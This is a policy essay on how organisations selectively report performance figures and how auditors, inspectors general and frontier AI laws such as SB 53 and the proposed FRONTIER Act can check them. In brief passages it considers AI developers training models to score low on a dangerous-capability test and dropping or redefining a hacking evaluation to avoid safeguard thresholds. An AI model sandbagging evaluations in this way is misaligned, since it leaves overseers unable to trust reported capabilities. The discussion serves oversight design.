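A company can avoid recasting past figures by replacing a measure such as "active users" with a new one such as "people reached", which has no history to recast. It can also decide that the change is not important enough to explain, or put the figure in a launch post or technical report that is not written for investors. The SEC's guidance interprets existing rules without changing them (EY, 2020), and in much of it the SEC asks companies to "consider" a disclosure. The guidance covers only companies that have to report to the SEC, so it would not apply to a privately held AI developer's system cards.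 It is hard to tell how many companies have recast a series because of the guidance, since a company with a bad redefinition to hide is the least likely to draw attention to it.

### Pre-specification

Medical trials show why researchers should choose their measures before seeing the results. If a drug does nothing, a trial that measures one outcome at the usual statistical threshold has a 5% chance of showing an apparent effect by luck, and measuring more outcomes raises that chance.

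| Outcomes measured | Chance that at least one looks significant by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. In practice outcomes tend to be correlated, so the real chances are lower, but they still rise as more outcomes are measured. A researcher who measures ten things and reports the best one can often present a useless drug as a success without falsifying anything. Researchers therefore commit to their outcomes in a public registry or a protocol before the trial, and readers can compare these with the published article.

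Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the outcomes specified in advance with those reported for trials in five leading journals, all of which had endorsed a common standard for reporting trials. They identified 58 misreported trials and wrote to the journals to correct each one as it came out. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, a separate study of medical journals, reports that the project covered 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016. Their articles left out 354 outcomes specified in advance and silently added 357 others, an average of about five of each per trial.

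Those totals are alarming, but they combine primary outcomes, on which a trial's conclusion rests, with secondary ones, which matter less. Researchers sometimes hold back secondary results for another article. They may also have a sound reason to add an outcome halfway through a trial, such as an unexpected side effect. The fault is in failing to disclose the addition, since one sentence in the article would let readers give the new outcome less weight.

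The study suggests that pre-specification alone is not enough, since nearly nine in ten of these trials departed from their own plans, even in journals that had publicly committed to correct reporting. But the researchers could detect these departures, including 357 added outcomes, only because the plans existed. Comparing trials from before and after registration became normal would give better evidence of whether registration changes results, but it could not fully separate the effect of registration from the effects of changes in treatments and trial methods over those years.

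A vague plan weakens the rule without breaking it. A researcher who registers "pain" can choose later among three pain scales and four dates. That gives twelve possible outcomes and, if they were independent, a 46% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. Registering "pain on a ten-point scale after 12 weeks" leaves only one outcome. Someone can also write the plan after seeing the data, or list fifty outcomes and discuss the best three. A registry with dated entries makes backdating difficult, but only a reader who compares the plan with the article can catch the other problems.

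An AI developer could easily do the same by registering the test, the number of runs, the model version, the harness and the rule for scoring cheating before it starts. If it then published only the best three of ten runs, anyone could see that seven were missing. Registering a test would not oblige the developer to publish the result, so the rule would also have to require it to report what happened to each registered test.

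American statistical agencies have a similar duty about timing. An OMB rule quoted in Doctors for America requires them to announce a release schedule and keep to it, and to publish "without limitation or selection to promote a particular policy position or group interest". Their parent departments must let them publish without clearing the content with outside officials. These duties come close to a ban on selective reporting, but they cover only designated statistical units, not the managers who report on an agency's performance. They are also hard to enforce from outside. The plaintiffs in the health case argued that the removals had breached these duties, but they lost the count that included this argument.

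### Access to the raw data

The rules described so far apply to figures the organisation itself publishes. An auditor with the underlying records can calculate other measures, including ones the organisation never considered or would prefer to keep unpublished.

Suppose a bus company's log lists six scheduled buses for one route. Five arrived 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9 minutes late, and the company cancelled the sixth.

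| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| On time means within ten minutes, cancelled buses left out | 100% |
| On time means within five minutes, cancelled buses left out | 60% |
| On time means within five minutes, cancelled buses counted as late | 50% |
| Average delay of the buses that ran | 4.4 minutes |

The company could publish the 100% figure and describe it truthfully. An auditor with the log can produce all four results in a few minutes, whether or not the company agrees that its measure was poor.

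CREW could count the apportionments that depended on undisclosed spend plans because the 2022 statute required OMB to publish the apportionments themselves, including footnotes, in a format that outsiders could analyse. OMB had never published such a count and would have had no reason to. Once the database was restored, CREW searched thousands of footnotes, calculated the share and compared it with earlier years. The auditors of Social Security's telephone service did much the same with call records, but they had a legal right to records that the agency had not published.

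Raw data are also the best defence against withdrawal, but only while the organisation keeps collecting them. The military, for example, stopped collecting its district ratings in Afghanistan. An organisation can also leave useful information out of its log, as Social Security did with the estimated waits it gave callers. A right to data therefore works better with a duty to keep specified records for a specified time, and an auditor would do well to ask for such a duty before any dispute.

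An outsider with enough data to calculate fifty measures can choose the most damaging one, just as the organisation chose the most flattering. Auditors can limit this by fixing their measures before they open the files, reporting all of them, and publishing their code. Sharing records can also expose patients, callers or trade secrets. An inspector can often address this by working inside the organisation's own systems and publishing only totals, though readers then have to trust the inspector.

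### Liability for leaving things out

A rule against false statements does little about accurate figures that mislead, but the SEC's guidance on metrics rests on a broader duty. As EY describes it, a company that gives a metric must also disclose any further material information needed to keep the metric from misleading readers in the circumstances. If a listed carmaker told investors that its driver-assistance feature crashed 40% less often than the average driver, but did not mention that the feature works only on motorways, the accuracy of the figure would not be a complete defence.

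The duty begins once a company has published something. A company that publishes no crash rate has not misled anyone by leaving motorways out of it. Liability for omissions can therefore make published figures more complete, but it will not by itself stop companies from withdrawing them, and it may even encourage them to publish nothing. It has to be combined with a duty to report, as it was for the robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise's lawyers could not easily argue that dragging a pedestrian was a detail, because the crash form included a written request to describe what happened after the impact.

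The Cruise case also suggests that liability may be a weak deterrent. Cruise filed two inadequate reports even though it could have owed a daily penalty for an inadequate report. It did so through a mixture of poor judgement and poor communication, which fines may not do much to change. When an omission is deliberate, deterrence depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery. If a company expects to gain $1 million by leaving something out and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $5 million to make the omission unprofitable on average. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties to three authorities, which at the same odds would outweigh only gains below about $420,000.

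The odds of discovery may often be worse than one in five, since nobody outside Cruise seems to have noticed the gaps in four of its older crash reports. NHTSA learned of the dragging because it also had the video. Giving overseers routine access to raw records therefore also makes fines more effective without increasing them, because omissions are more likely to be discovered.

Companies respond to this kind of liability by disclosing more than anyone can read. A 300-page report can be complete and still mention the failed tests only in an appendix, where a busy regulator may miss them. Requiring a summary at the front, with the same items in the same order every time, makes failed tests harder to miss. An organisation can also avoid having a result to disclose by not running the test.

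### What the rules cost

These rules all make measures harder to change, but some measures ought to change. Social Security's average speed of answer kept its definition but became a poor guide to how long callers waited once most of those who reached an employee did so through a callback. A statute requiring only this measure would have forced the agency to publish a misleading number. The military had a similar reason to drop its district ratings when its strategy moved from holding territory to negotiating, but it should have replaced them.

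Fixed measures are also easier to game, as Goodhart's observation implies, because an organisation has years to learn how to do well on them. An AI developer that knows which dangerous-capability test will decide its obligations has an incentive to train its model to score low on that particular test.

Reporting also takes staff time. The Treasury estimated that its annual survey of rescued banks took the banks about 51,000 hours a year in total, or about 28 people working full time. That is modest relative to the sums involved, but it would not be for a small charity or a local office.

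Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. A rule can let an organisation change a measure if it publishes the old and new versions side by side for a year, which lets readers connect the two series and discourages the organisation from changing the measure lightly. A regulator can review each compulsory measure every few years and drop those that nobody uses. To discourage gaming, an inspector with access to raw data can keep a small public set of fixed measures and choose an additional one after the reporting period ends, when the organisation can no longer adjust its behaviour to suit it. Choosing a measure afterwards requires good records and an inspector whom the organisation cannot pressure into picking a convenient one.

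No single rule covers every tactic. The table shows how much each rule helps against withdrawing a measure, redefining it, excluding awkward cases, and publishing a figure too late to be useful.

| Rule | Withdrawal | Redefinition | Exclusion of cases | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and give notice | Strong if a statute names the measure; weak if it requires only "adequate" notice | Weak | Weak, as the spend plans showed | Strong if it sets a deadline |
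| Duty to explain and recast | None | Strong if the old records exist | Only when the exclusion is new | None |
| Pre-specification | Makes a missing result visible | Makes the change visible | Strong if the plan states which cases count | Strong if the plan has a release date |
| Access to raw data | Strong while the organisation still collects the data | Strong | Strong if the log includes the excluded cases | Helps the auditor, and the public once the auditor reports |
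| Liability for omissions | Only where there is a duty to report | Where the new figure misleads | Strong if someone discovers the omission | Only where there is a deadline |

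## What protects the inspector from those it inspects?

An auditor with the raw records can undo most kinds of selective reporting, but only if the audited organisation cannot remove the auditor, shrink the auditor's office, withhold the records or rewrite the report. US inspectors general (IGs) have some legal protection against all four. The second Trump administration has put that protection under unusual strain. According to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*, President Trump has removed more IGs than all other presidents combined.

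### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen IGs by two-sentence email, citing "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The Partnership for Public Service (2026) counts 16 dismissals, while Public Citizen counts 17, plus at least four later ones. Trump dismissed 11 of 13 IGs at cabinet departments.

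A president may remove an IG for any reason, but since a 2022 amendment the required 30-day notice to Congress must give detailed, case-specific reasons. "Changing priorities" is not case-specific, because it could apply to any IG. The notice gives Congress a month to object and the IG a month to finish current work. A president who wants to stop an awkward audit must also face the embarrassment of putting some other reason in writing.

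Eight of the dismissed IGs, including those of the Defense, State and Education Departments, sued on 12 February. The government responded that the law does not require a president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before dismissing an IG, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. On that reading, a president would still have to notify Congress in writing, but Congress would lose the month it has to object before the dismissal.

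On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate any of the fired IGs, although she thought it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, Law360 reported. She acknowledged that the IGs may have "deserved better from their government", but a court reinstates an official only if money cannot repair the harm, and she found that losing 30 days' notice was not such a harm. Trump could also have sent the notice and lawfully removed the same people a month later. At a hearing in March, she had raised the possibility that he would put them on leave in the meantime.

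Her reasoning about the remedy is hard to fault, but it leaves the notice rule with very little force. Notice gives a dismissed IG only 30 more days in office. It may matter much more to Congress and the public, because an IG can publish a great deal in a month, but neither was a plaintiff, though 29 Democratic senators filed a brief in support. A future president who ignores the rule can expect the government to owe some back salary at most.

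Remedies other than reinstatement are still undecided. Reyes postponed that decision until the Supreme Court had ruled in another case about a fired official, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare for motions that could end the case without a trial.

Meanwhile, the administration had been filling the vacancies. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Trump chose Cheryl Mason, who had been senior adviser to the department's secretary (Katz and Alms, 2026, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*). The Act's rule on political affiliation does not clearly bar someone who has just worked for the person under inspection. Mason may prove independent, but her office audits the department's figures on patients' waiting times, and her previous job gives readers a reason to doubt a favourable audit regardless of the evidence in it.

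### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. A statute allowed the president to remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump dismissed her in 2025 without claiming any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this limit was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

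In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasons that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president, so officials who enforce the law are using the President's power and the President must be able to remove them at will. Voters can then hold one person responsible for what those officials do. Roberts adds that insulating an agency from the President does not remove it from politics, because the agency tends to become more obedient to Congress.

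The argument has some force for IGs. An IG whom nobody could remove might pursue a grudge, or sit on complaints for years, and voters would have no way to respond. A president also answers for waste in the departments and has a legitimate interest in who looks for it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removing such officials and that the Constitutional Convention did not debate the question. Congress had been creating agencies with some independence since 1887. Her dissent also predicts "chaos" in the lower courts over everything the majority left undecided, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

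A narrower reply applies to IGs, who do not make policy or run programmes, so a president rarely needs to remove one to get a policy carried out. Part of an IG's job is to tell Congress what the executive branch would rather keep quiet, and a president who can replace IGs without explanation can influence what they report. The notice rule also still leaves the President free to dismiss an IG.

The ruling does not settle which of these arguments is right, because the Court struck down a limit on the *reasons* for removal and the Inspector General Act contains no such limit. The justices were not asked whether Congress may require a month's delay and a written explanation, and the ruling contains support for both sides. Roberts quotes James Madison's view that the legislature "has no right to diminish or modify" the removal power, and a compulsory month's delay might do so. But he also declines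 to define the limits of executive power, and he cites an older case that contrasted filing lawsuits for the government with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate.

An IG's audits fit that last description well, but arrests, search warrants and the health IG's power to exclude suppliers fit it badly. Justice Thomas, who otherwise agreed with Roberts, did not join this part of the opinion, so it had only five votes.

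The position also depends on who appoints the IG.

| Official | Who appoints | Position after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| IG of a cabinet department | The President, with the Senate's consent | The President may remove the IG; nobody has yet tested the notice rule against the ruling |
| IG of a smaller agency with a single head | The agency head | An 1886 ruling may let Congress limit removal |
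| IG of a commission, such as the FTC | The commissioners | The same, but the President can now remove FTC commissioners at will, and probably those of similar bodies |

The 1886 ruling *United States v. Perkins* held that when Congress lets a department head appoint lesser officers, it may also restrict their removal. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first decision on whether *Perkins* still applies after *Slaughter*. The government had dismissed Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, and argued that *Slaughter* allowed the President to remove such officials at will too. Trial judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected the argument, but Baker and colleagues expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

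If his view prevails, Congress could protect the IG of a small agency more firmly than the IG of the Defense Department. That would be odd, since the Defense Department spends far more and publishes far more important figures.

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also ruled for a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, finding that the administration had not let her argue her case before Trump dismissed her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A hearing could change the outcome because a president needs a cause to remove a governor. The law requires no particular cause to remove an IG, so notice can only delay the removal, and a judge can do little for an IG who didn't receive it.

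### Fewer staff and fewer reports

In July 2026 the Partnership for Public Service reported that the remaining IG offices in cabinet departments were producing less. It compared the audits and investigations listed in their semiannual reports for October 2025 to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. Audit reports were down 15% on average and investigative reports 25%. The Education Department's IG issued 66% fewer audits.

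| Department | IG staff | Investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average cabinet department | −19% | −25% |

One weakness of the figures is that the half-year includes the government shutdown of late 2025, whose 43 days make up nearly a quarter of the period. The Partnership discusses the shutdown as a cause of late semiannual reports but not of missing audits, though an office that closed for six weeks would also have finished fewer audits. The shutdown does less to explain why the three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. Three offices are a small sample, but one would expect this pattern if investigators had left, since IGs choose most of their investigations and can drop them when they are short of staff.

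The Partnership also counted reports without judging them, as it acknowledges, so an office could raise its total by splitting one audit into three. In August it revised its audit figures for Veterans Affairs after receiving advice on which metric to use. It announced the change in a note at the top of the page but did not give the old figures, so new readers cannot see how much difference the choice of metric made.

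Its staffing average gives small and large departments equal weight. If an office of 100 loses 30 people and an office of 1,000 loses 80, the average loss is 19%, but the two together have lost only 10% of their staff. This may partly explain why Public Citizen, counting all IG employees, found a smaller fall of about 12% in March, according to Government Executive (2026). The two counts also cover different dates and offices.

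IG offices lost nearly a fifth of their staff while the administration was cutting the federal workforce as a whole, but budget cuts by Congress do not seem to be the cause. The administration has repeatedly asked for less money, and its fiscal year 2027 request would leave the cabinet departments' IGs with 12% less on average than in 2024, according to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*. But Congress has on average declined to cut their funding since 2024, the Partnership for Public Service found. Inflation would account for some of the staff loss, since a flat budget pays for fewer people each year. Even so, a guaranteed budget would probably not have prevented the loss unless the IGs had also controlled their own hiring.

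In the next round of cuts, the White House has proposed removing 85 posts and nearly $22 million from the Department of Homeland Security's IG while raising the department's own budget by 5.7%. The administration concedes in its budget documents that the reductions "will impact the OIG's capacity to perform oversight", according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*.

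The bodies that IGs share can also lose their funding. In 2025 the White House budget office cut off funds to the council that trains IGs, reviews their work and runs oversight.gov, which gathers their reports. The council's acting chair, Tammy Hull, warned Congress that it would shut down, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*. The council was still operating the following July, when a House committee wrote to it.

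Not every IG sees decline. *Despite firings* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that one acting IG told an accounting conference in July 2026 that this was "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the government's focus on fraud. That may well be true of fraud work, which the administration wants. But exposing a benefit cheat or a dishonest contractor embarrasses an agency much less than finding that its headline figure misleads the public. An IG's office could therefore have plenty of cases and strong support from above while no longer examining the measures its agency publishes.

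### When a department withholds records

In 2025, the Education Department's IG asked how many people the department had lost and from which offices. The administration had cut 1,579 of the department's 3,902 staff, or 40%, between 20 January and 31 March. The department did not hand over everything the auditors requested. It cancelled some interviews and insisted that its lawyers attend others.

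The auditors worked around this by looking up colleagues in the department's Microsoft Office and Teams software to see who had left, according to FedScoop's *Education CIO office lost more than half of its employees*. In June 2026 they published an 83-page report with a formal "scope limitation", meaning that missing evidence had kept them from fully answering the question. They had found suboffices with no staff left that appeared to have had duties under federal law, including some responsible for the department's computer security.

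In its defense, the department cited the lawsuits it faced over the cuts, and a deputy general counsel called the presence of lawyers "a necessary safeguard rather than a barrier". A department in litigation has reason to be careful about what its staff say. But the IG's office is part of the department, and it replied that it had long handled material from lawsuits without trouble. It also noted that the department never explained how granting access would have breached a court order.

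The department's other defence was that the auditors had stopped counting two weeks after the main cuts, so they missed people it later called back to work. This is a fair criticism of a report that appeared 15 months after its cut-off date. The department also said it had gone on meeting its legal duties for more than a year. The auditors answered that they could not verify the claim because the department had supplied no evidence. The department had the records to provide a more current picture.

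The case shows the practical limits of a right of access. The Act makes no exception for lawsuits, but when the department refused to provide some records, the IG could only describe the refusal and publish what remained. The auditors could count the people who had left because the software still listed them. If the department had withheld the only copy of a performance measure, the auditors could have reported only the refusal.

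Joseph Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's IG, whom Trump appointed in his first term, wrote to the congressional committees that oversee the department on 2 March 2026 to complain that his office's work was being obstructed. Public Citizen, which cites the letter, also quotes an IG's complaint that an agency's "intransigence is impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications". These are accusations by one party to a dispute, and the law lets some secretaries restrict an IG's work on national security.

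Outsiders would normally look for a fuller account in the semiannual report, but Cuffari's office published its report for the six months to September 2025 nine months after that period ended. The next one had not appeared by mid-August 2026. The office blamed the earlier delay on repeated shutdowns, and the department had gone through three lapses in funding. Congress was reading a serious allegation without the report that should have put it in context.

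### Who has the last word on the text

Agencies can ask for changes to a draft at the comment stage. The total waiting time disappeared from the Social Security audit after that stage, and nobody has explained why. The Education Department asked for a passage on how court orders had limited what the department could share, and objected that the finding about legal duties "risks confusing the public", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Some Education Department cuts 'appear' to impact legal duties, OIG says*. The IG changed nothing, said so in the final report and answered the objections there.

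No rule required either office to show what the agency had asked for. The Education office chose to show it, so readers can judge both sides, while readers of the Social Security report could not know there had been a disagreement.

Australia has gone some way towards such a rule. Its Auditor-General must send a proposed performance audit to the body concerned, which has 28 days to comment, and must print the written comments in the final report. An agency that wants a figure removed therefore has to argue for it in public, unless it makes the request orally. A stricter rule would close that gap by requiring the auditor to list every finding or figure dropped between the formal draft and the final report, with a sentence on the reason. Most entries would be routine corrections of fact. The list might make auditors slower to put doubtful figures in a draft, which is a drawback because the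 comment stage exists to catch mistakes before they do harm.

The IGs' own council can also alter a conclusion. It investigates complaints against IGs, usually by assigning the case to another IG's office. In July 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told the council that the Government Accountability Office had found that the council's final reports sometimes did not reflect the conclusions of the office that investigated. The committee threatened to take this duty away from the council. A list of changes would have been as useful there as at Social Security, and the episode gives some support to those who doubt that independence alone makes an overseer reliable.

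### Would an auditor who answers to Congress be safer?

An alternative is to move the auditor out of the President's reach. GAO already works for Congress, and only Congress can remove the Comptroller General before the 15-year term ends. *Slaughter* does not threaten this arrangement on its face, since Roberts writes that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions.

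The protection comes with limits on what GAO can do. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress therefore cannot give GAO the power to fine an agency or order it to restore a table, though it might give that power to an executive body. GAO also works from outside the agency, so it has to ask for records that an IG's staff may be able to find on their own computers.

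An agency can ignore a request for documents. The think tank CBPP (2025), a critic of the administration, accuses it of directing agencies not to cooperate with GAO at all, though the accusation does not show how many requests went unanswered. But job security does not help an inspector obtain documents that an agency withholds. GAO has to go to court to get them, and the one time it did so, it failed.

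In 2002 the Comptroller General sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records showing whom his energy task force had met. Judge John Bates dismissed the suit, ruling that the Comptroller General had no personal stake in the records and that neither house of Congress nor any committee had authorised him to sue. GAO did not appeal. An agency that refuses to give GAO records today can expect a long argument over whether the court should hear the case before any ruling on the records themselves.

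Congress could help by authorising such suits in advance, for both GAO and IGs. Courts would probably scrutinise a suit by an IG more closely, since it would set one part of the executive branch against another and a president might order the IG to withdraw it, or dismiss the IG. A precise duty would also help, as it did in the case over the apportionment database. A duty to give the auditor listed records within 20 days, or else publish a list of the records withheld and the legal ground for each, would be similarly easy to enforce. Even if nobody enforced it, the public would learn something from a blank or evasive list.

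Britain protects its state auditor in several ways. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, is an officer of the House of Commons, serves one ten-year term, and can be removed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. A commission made up mainly of members of Parliament examines the office's budget, so the Treasury, which the office audits, does not set it.

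Copying this piece by piece might achieve little. A fixed term for American IGs would not stop a president from dismissing them before it ended. A renewable term would be worse than no term, because an IG hoping for a second would have a reason to please whoever grants it. Most IGs now serve without a term, which has let many stay under presidents of both parties. A long, single term with an effective rule against early removal would be an improvement, but after *Slaughter* Congress may be able to give both only to officials who do not exercise executive power, or perhaps to IGs appointed by agency heads.

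A guaranteed budget is constitutionally simpler, since Congress already decides what each IG may spend. It could set the amount as a share of the agency's own budget, so that the Homeland Security IG would have grown with the department instead of facing a cut. The share would also need a floor, because otherwise an agency that was dismantling itself, like the Education Department in 2025, would shrink its auditor just when its figures most needed checking. Congress can also use money to pressure an auditor who depends on it.

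## Who has legal power to check frontier AI developers' figures?

Even an inspector general with a secure post and a guaranteed budget would have no general right to inspect an AI company's files. As of December 2026, the legal powers over frontier developers' figures belong mainly to the European Commission and to state officials in the United States. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add licensed private assessors and a federal official to oversee them. No enacted law or pending bill appears to create an inspector general for frontier AI.

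### The laws already on the books

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but they choose which tests to run.

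In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53, as passed in 2025, provides less clearly for verification than for trust, and it requires no outside audit. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. The Attorney General can sue over a violation but first needs some reason to suspect one. Singer and colleagues also argue that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

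New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules for developers.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because the regulator can test the model itself. The European Commission's AI Office can demand a developer's documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The strictest duties generally start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a report on each model.

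| | Who checks | Who pays | Access to records | What the public sees | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | The state | What developers file, and more in an investigation | Framework and a report on each model, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | New state office; Attorney General | Fees on large developers | What developers file, and whatever the office's rules add | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
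| EU AI Act | AI Office | The EU; developers pay outside evaluators they hire | Documents on request, and the model itself | Summaries, where the code calls for them | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yearly auditor, licensed assessor, new Under Secretary | The developer | Auditor and assessor see the records, staff and systems they reasonably need | Redacted audit and assessment reports, and a report on each model | $1 million per violation per day for reporting and audit failures; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |

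The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. bill, would fine developers $1 million a day for a reporting or audit failure. That is less than 1% of the roughly $137 million that a developer with annual sales of $50 billion takes in each day. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, and a single failure would have to last about four years for fines under the U.S. bill to reach that amount. The U.S. Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

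### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold, counting affiliates | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
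| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But if the company followed a weak framework, the auditor has to report that it complied.

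An independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether the framework is good enough, and only the very large developers would have to hire one. A firm that wants to be an IVO would send the Commerce Department a plan listing the benchmarks, measures and methods it would use. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could license the firm only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

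The IVO could then see the developer's unredacted records and talk to its staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The bill provides no comment stage at which a company could ask the IVO to remove a figure, as may have happened with the total waiting time in the Social Security audit, but it doesn't stop an IVO from showing the company a draft. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge the response. The developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

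The developer chooses its IVO and would presumably pay it. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could bring better methods and lower prices, but it could also favour assessors that find the fewest problems. The bill partly addresses this by taking away an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to record problems. They have less to fear from the courts, because the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct.

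The Under Secretary would also set minimum standards for frameworks, order extra assessments and settle disputes over redactions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official and keep the power to suspend a dangerous model by emergency order. Part of the Commerce Department's job is to promote American business, so the regulator would sit in a department with a stake in the companies' success.

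GAO would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs, including how many there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the industry, and would recommend changes. GAO is a sensible choice because it belongs to Congress, but it would study the market and would not be asked to recheck particular assessments. Its first report may also have little to describe, because it is due within a year of enactment. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. If no IVO with spare capacity ever gets a licence, the duty to hire one never starts.

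### Where the bill stands

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Eleven other or overlapping AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

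The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause is aimed at. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the two lead sponsors, has since changed her position. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated bill that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one, Targeted News Service reported. Ten days later she had not published the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

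The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, and would then have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear, and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects a push on frontier model safety but considers the scope and timing uncertain, since a Republican president would have to sign whatever passes.

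Supporters and critics of the FRONTIER Act disagree over state law, but both see flaws in the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a release of endorsements carried by Capitol Releases, but added that it still had flaws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, protected employees who report wrongdoing, and the FRONTIER Act does not. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could use the bill's confidential channel for reporting incidents and then lose their job for it. This matters particularly for missing figures, because an abandoned test may leave little trace outside the memories of the people who ran it.

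### One dropped test under each law

Suppose a large developer gave its last model 50 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 61%, below the 70% at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The next model succeeds on 24% of single attempts, up from 17% for the old one. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the new model would solve about 75% of tasks under the five-attempt rule, enough to require the stronger safeguards.

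The company would rather not publish 75%. It could run the test and leave out the result, or stop running the test. It could also start counting single attempts and publish 24%, which would look like a large drop from last year's 61%.

Leaving out the result is the riskiest choice. California requires large developers to publish the results of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would require the results of "each" assessment. A company could still argue that its "assessment" was its overall judgement about hacking and that the 50 tasks were one of many inputs. The bill's wording makes that argument harder but doesn't rule it out.

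If the company's framework names the test, the company has to run it or change the framework. The California and New York laws require the company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. But if the framework promises only "appropriate cybersecurity evaluations", the company can drop the test without telling anyone, much as a medical researcher who registers "pain" as an outcome can choose the scale later. A yearly auditor would find that the company had complied. An IVO could object that the remaining tests were inadequate, but only at a very large developer.

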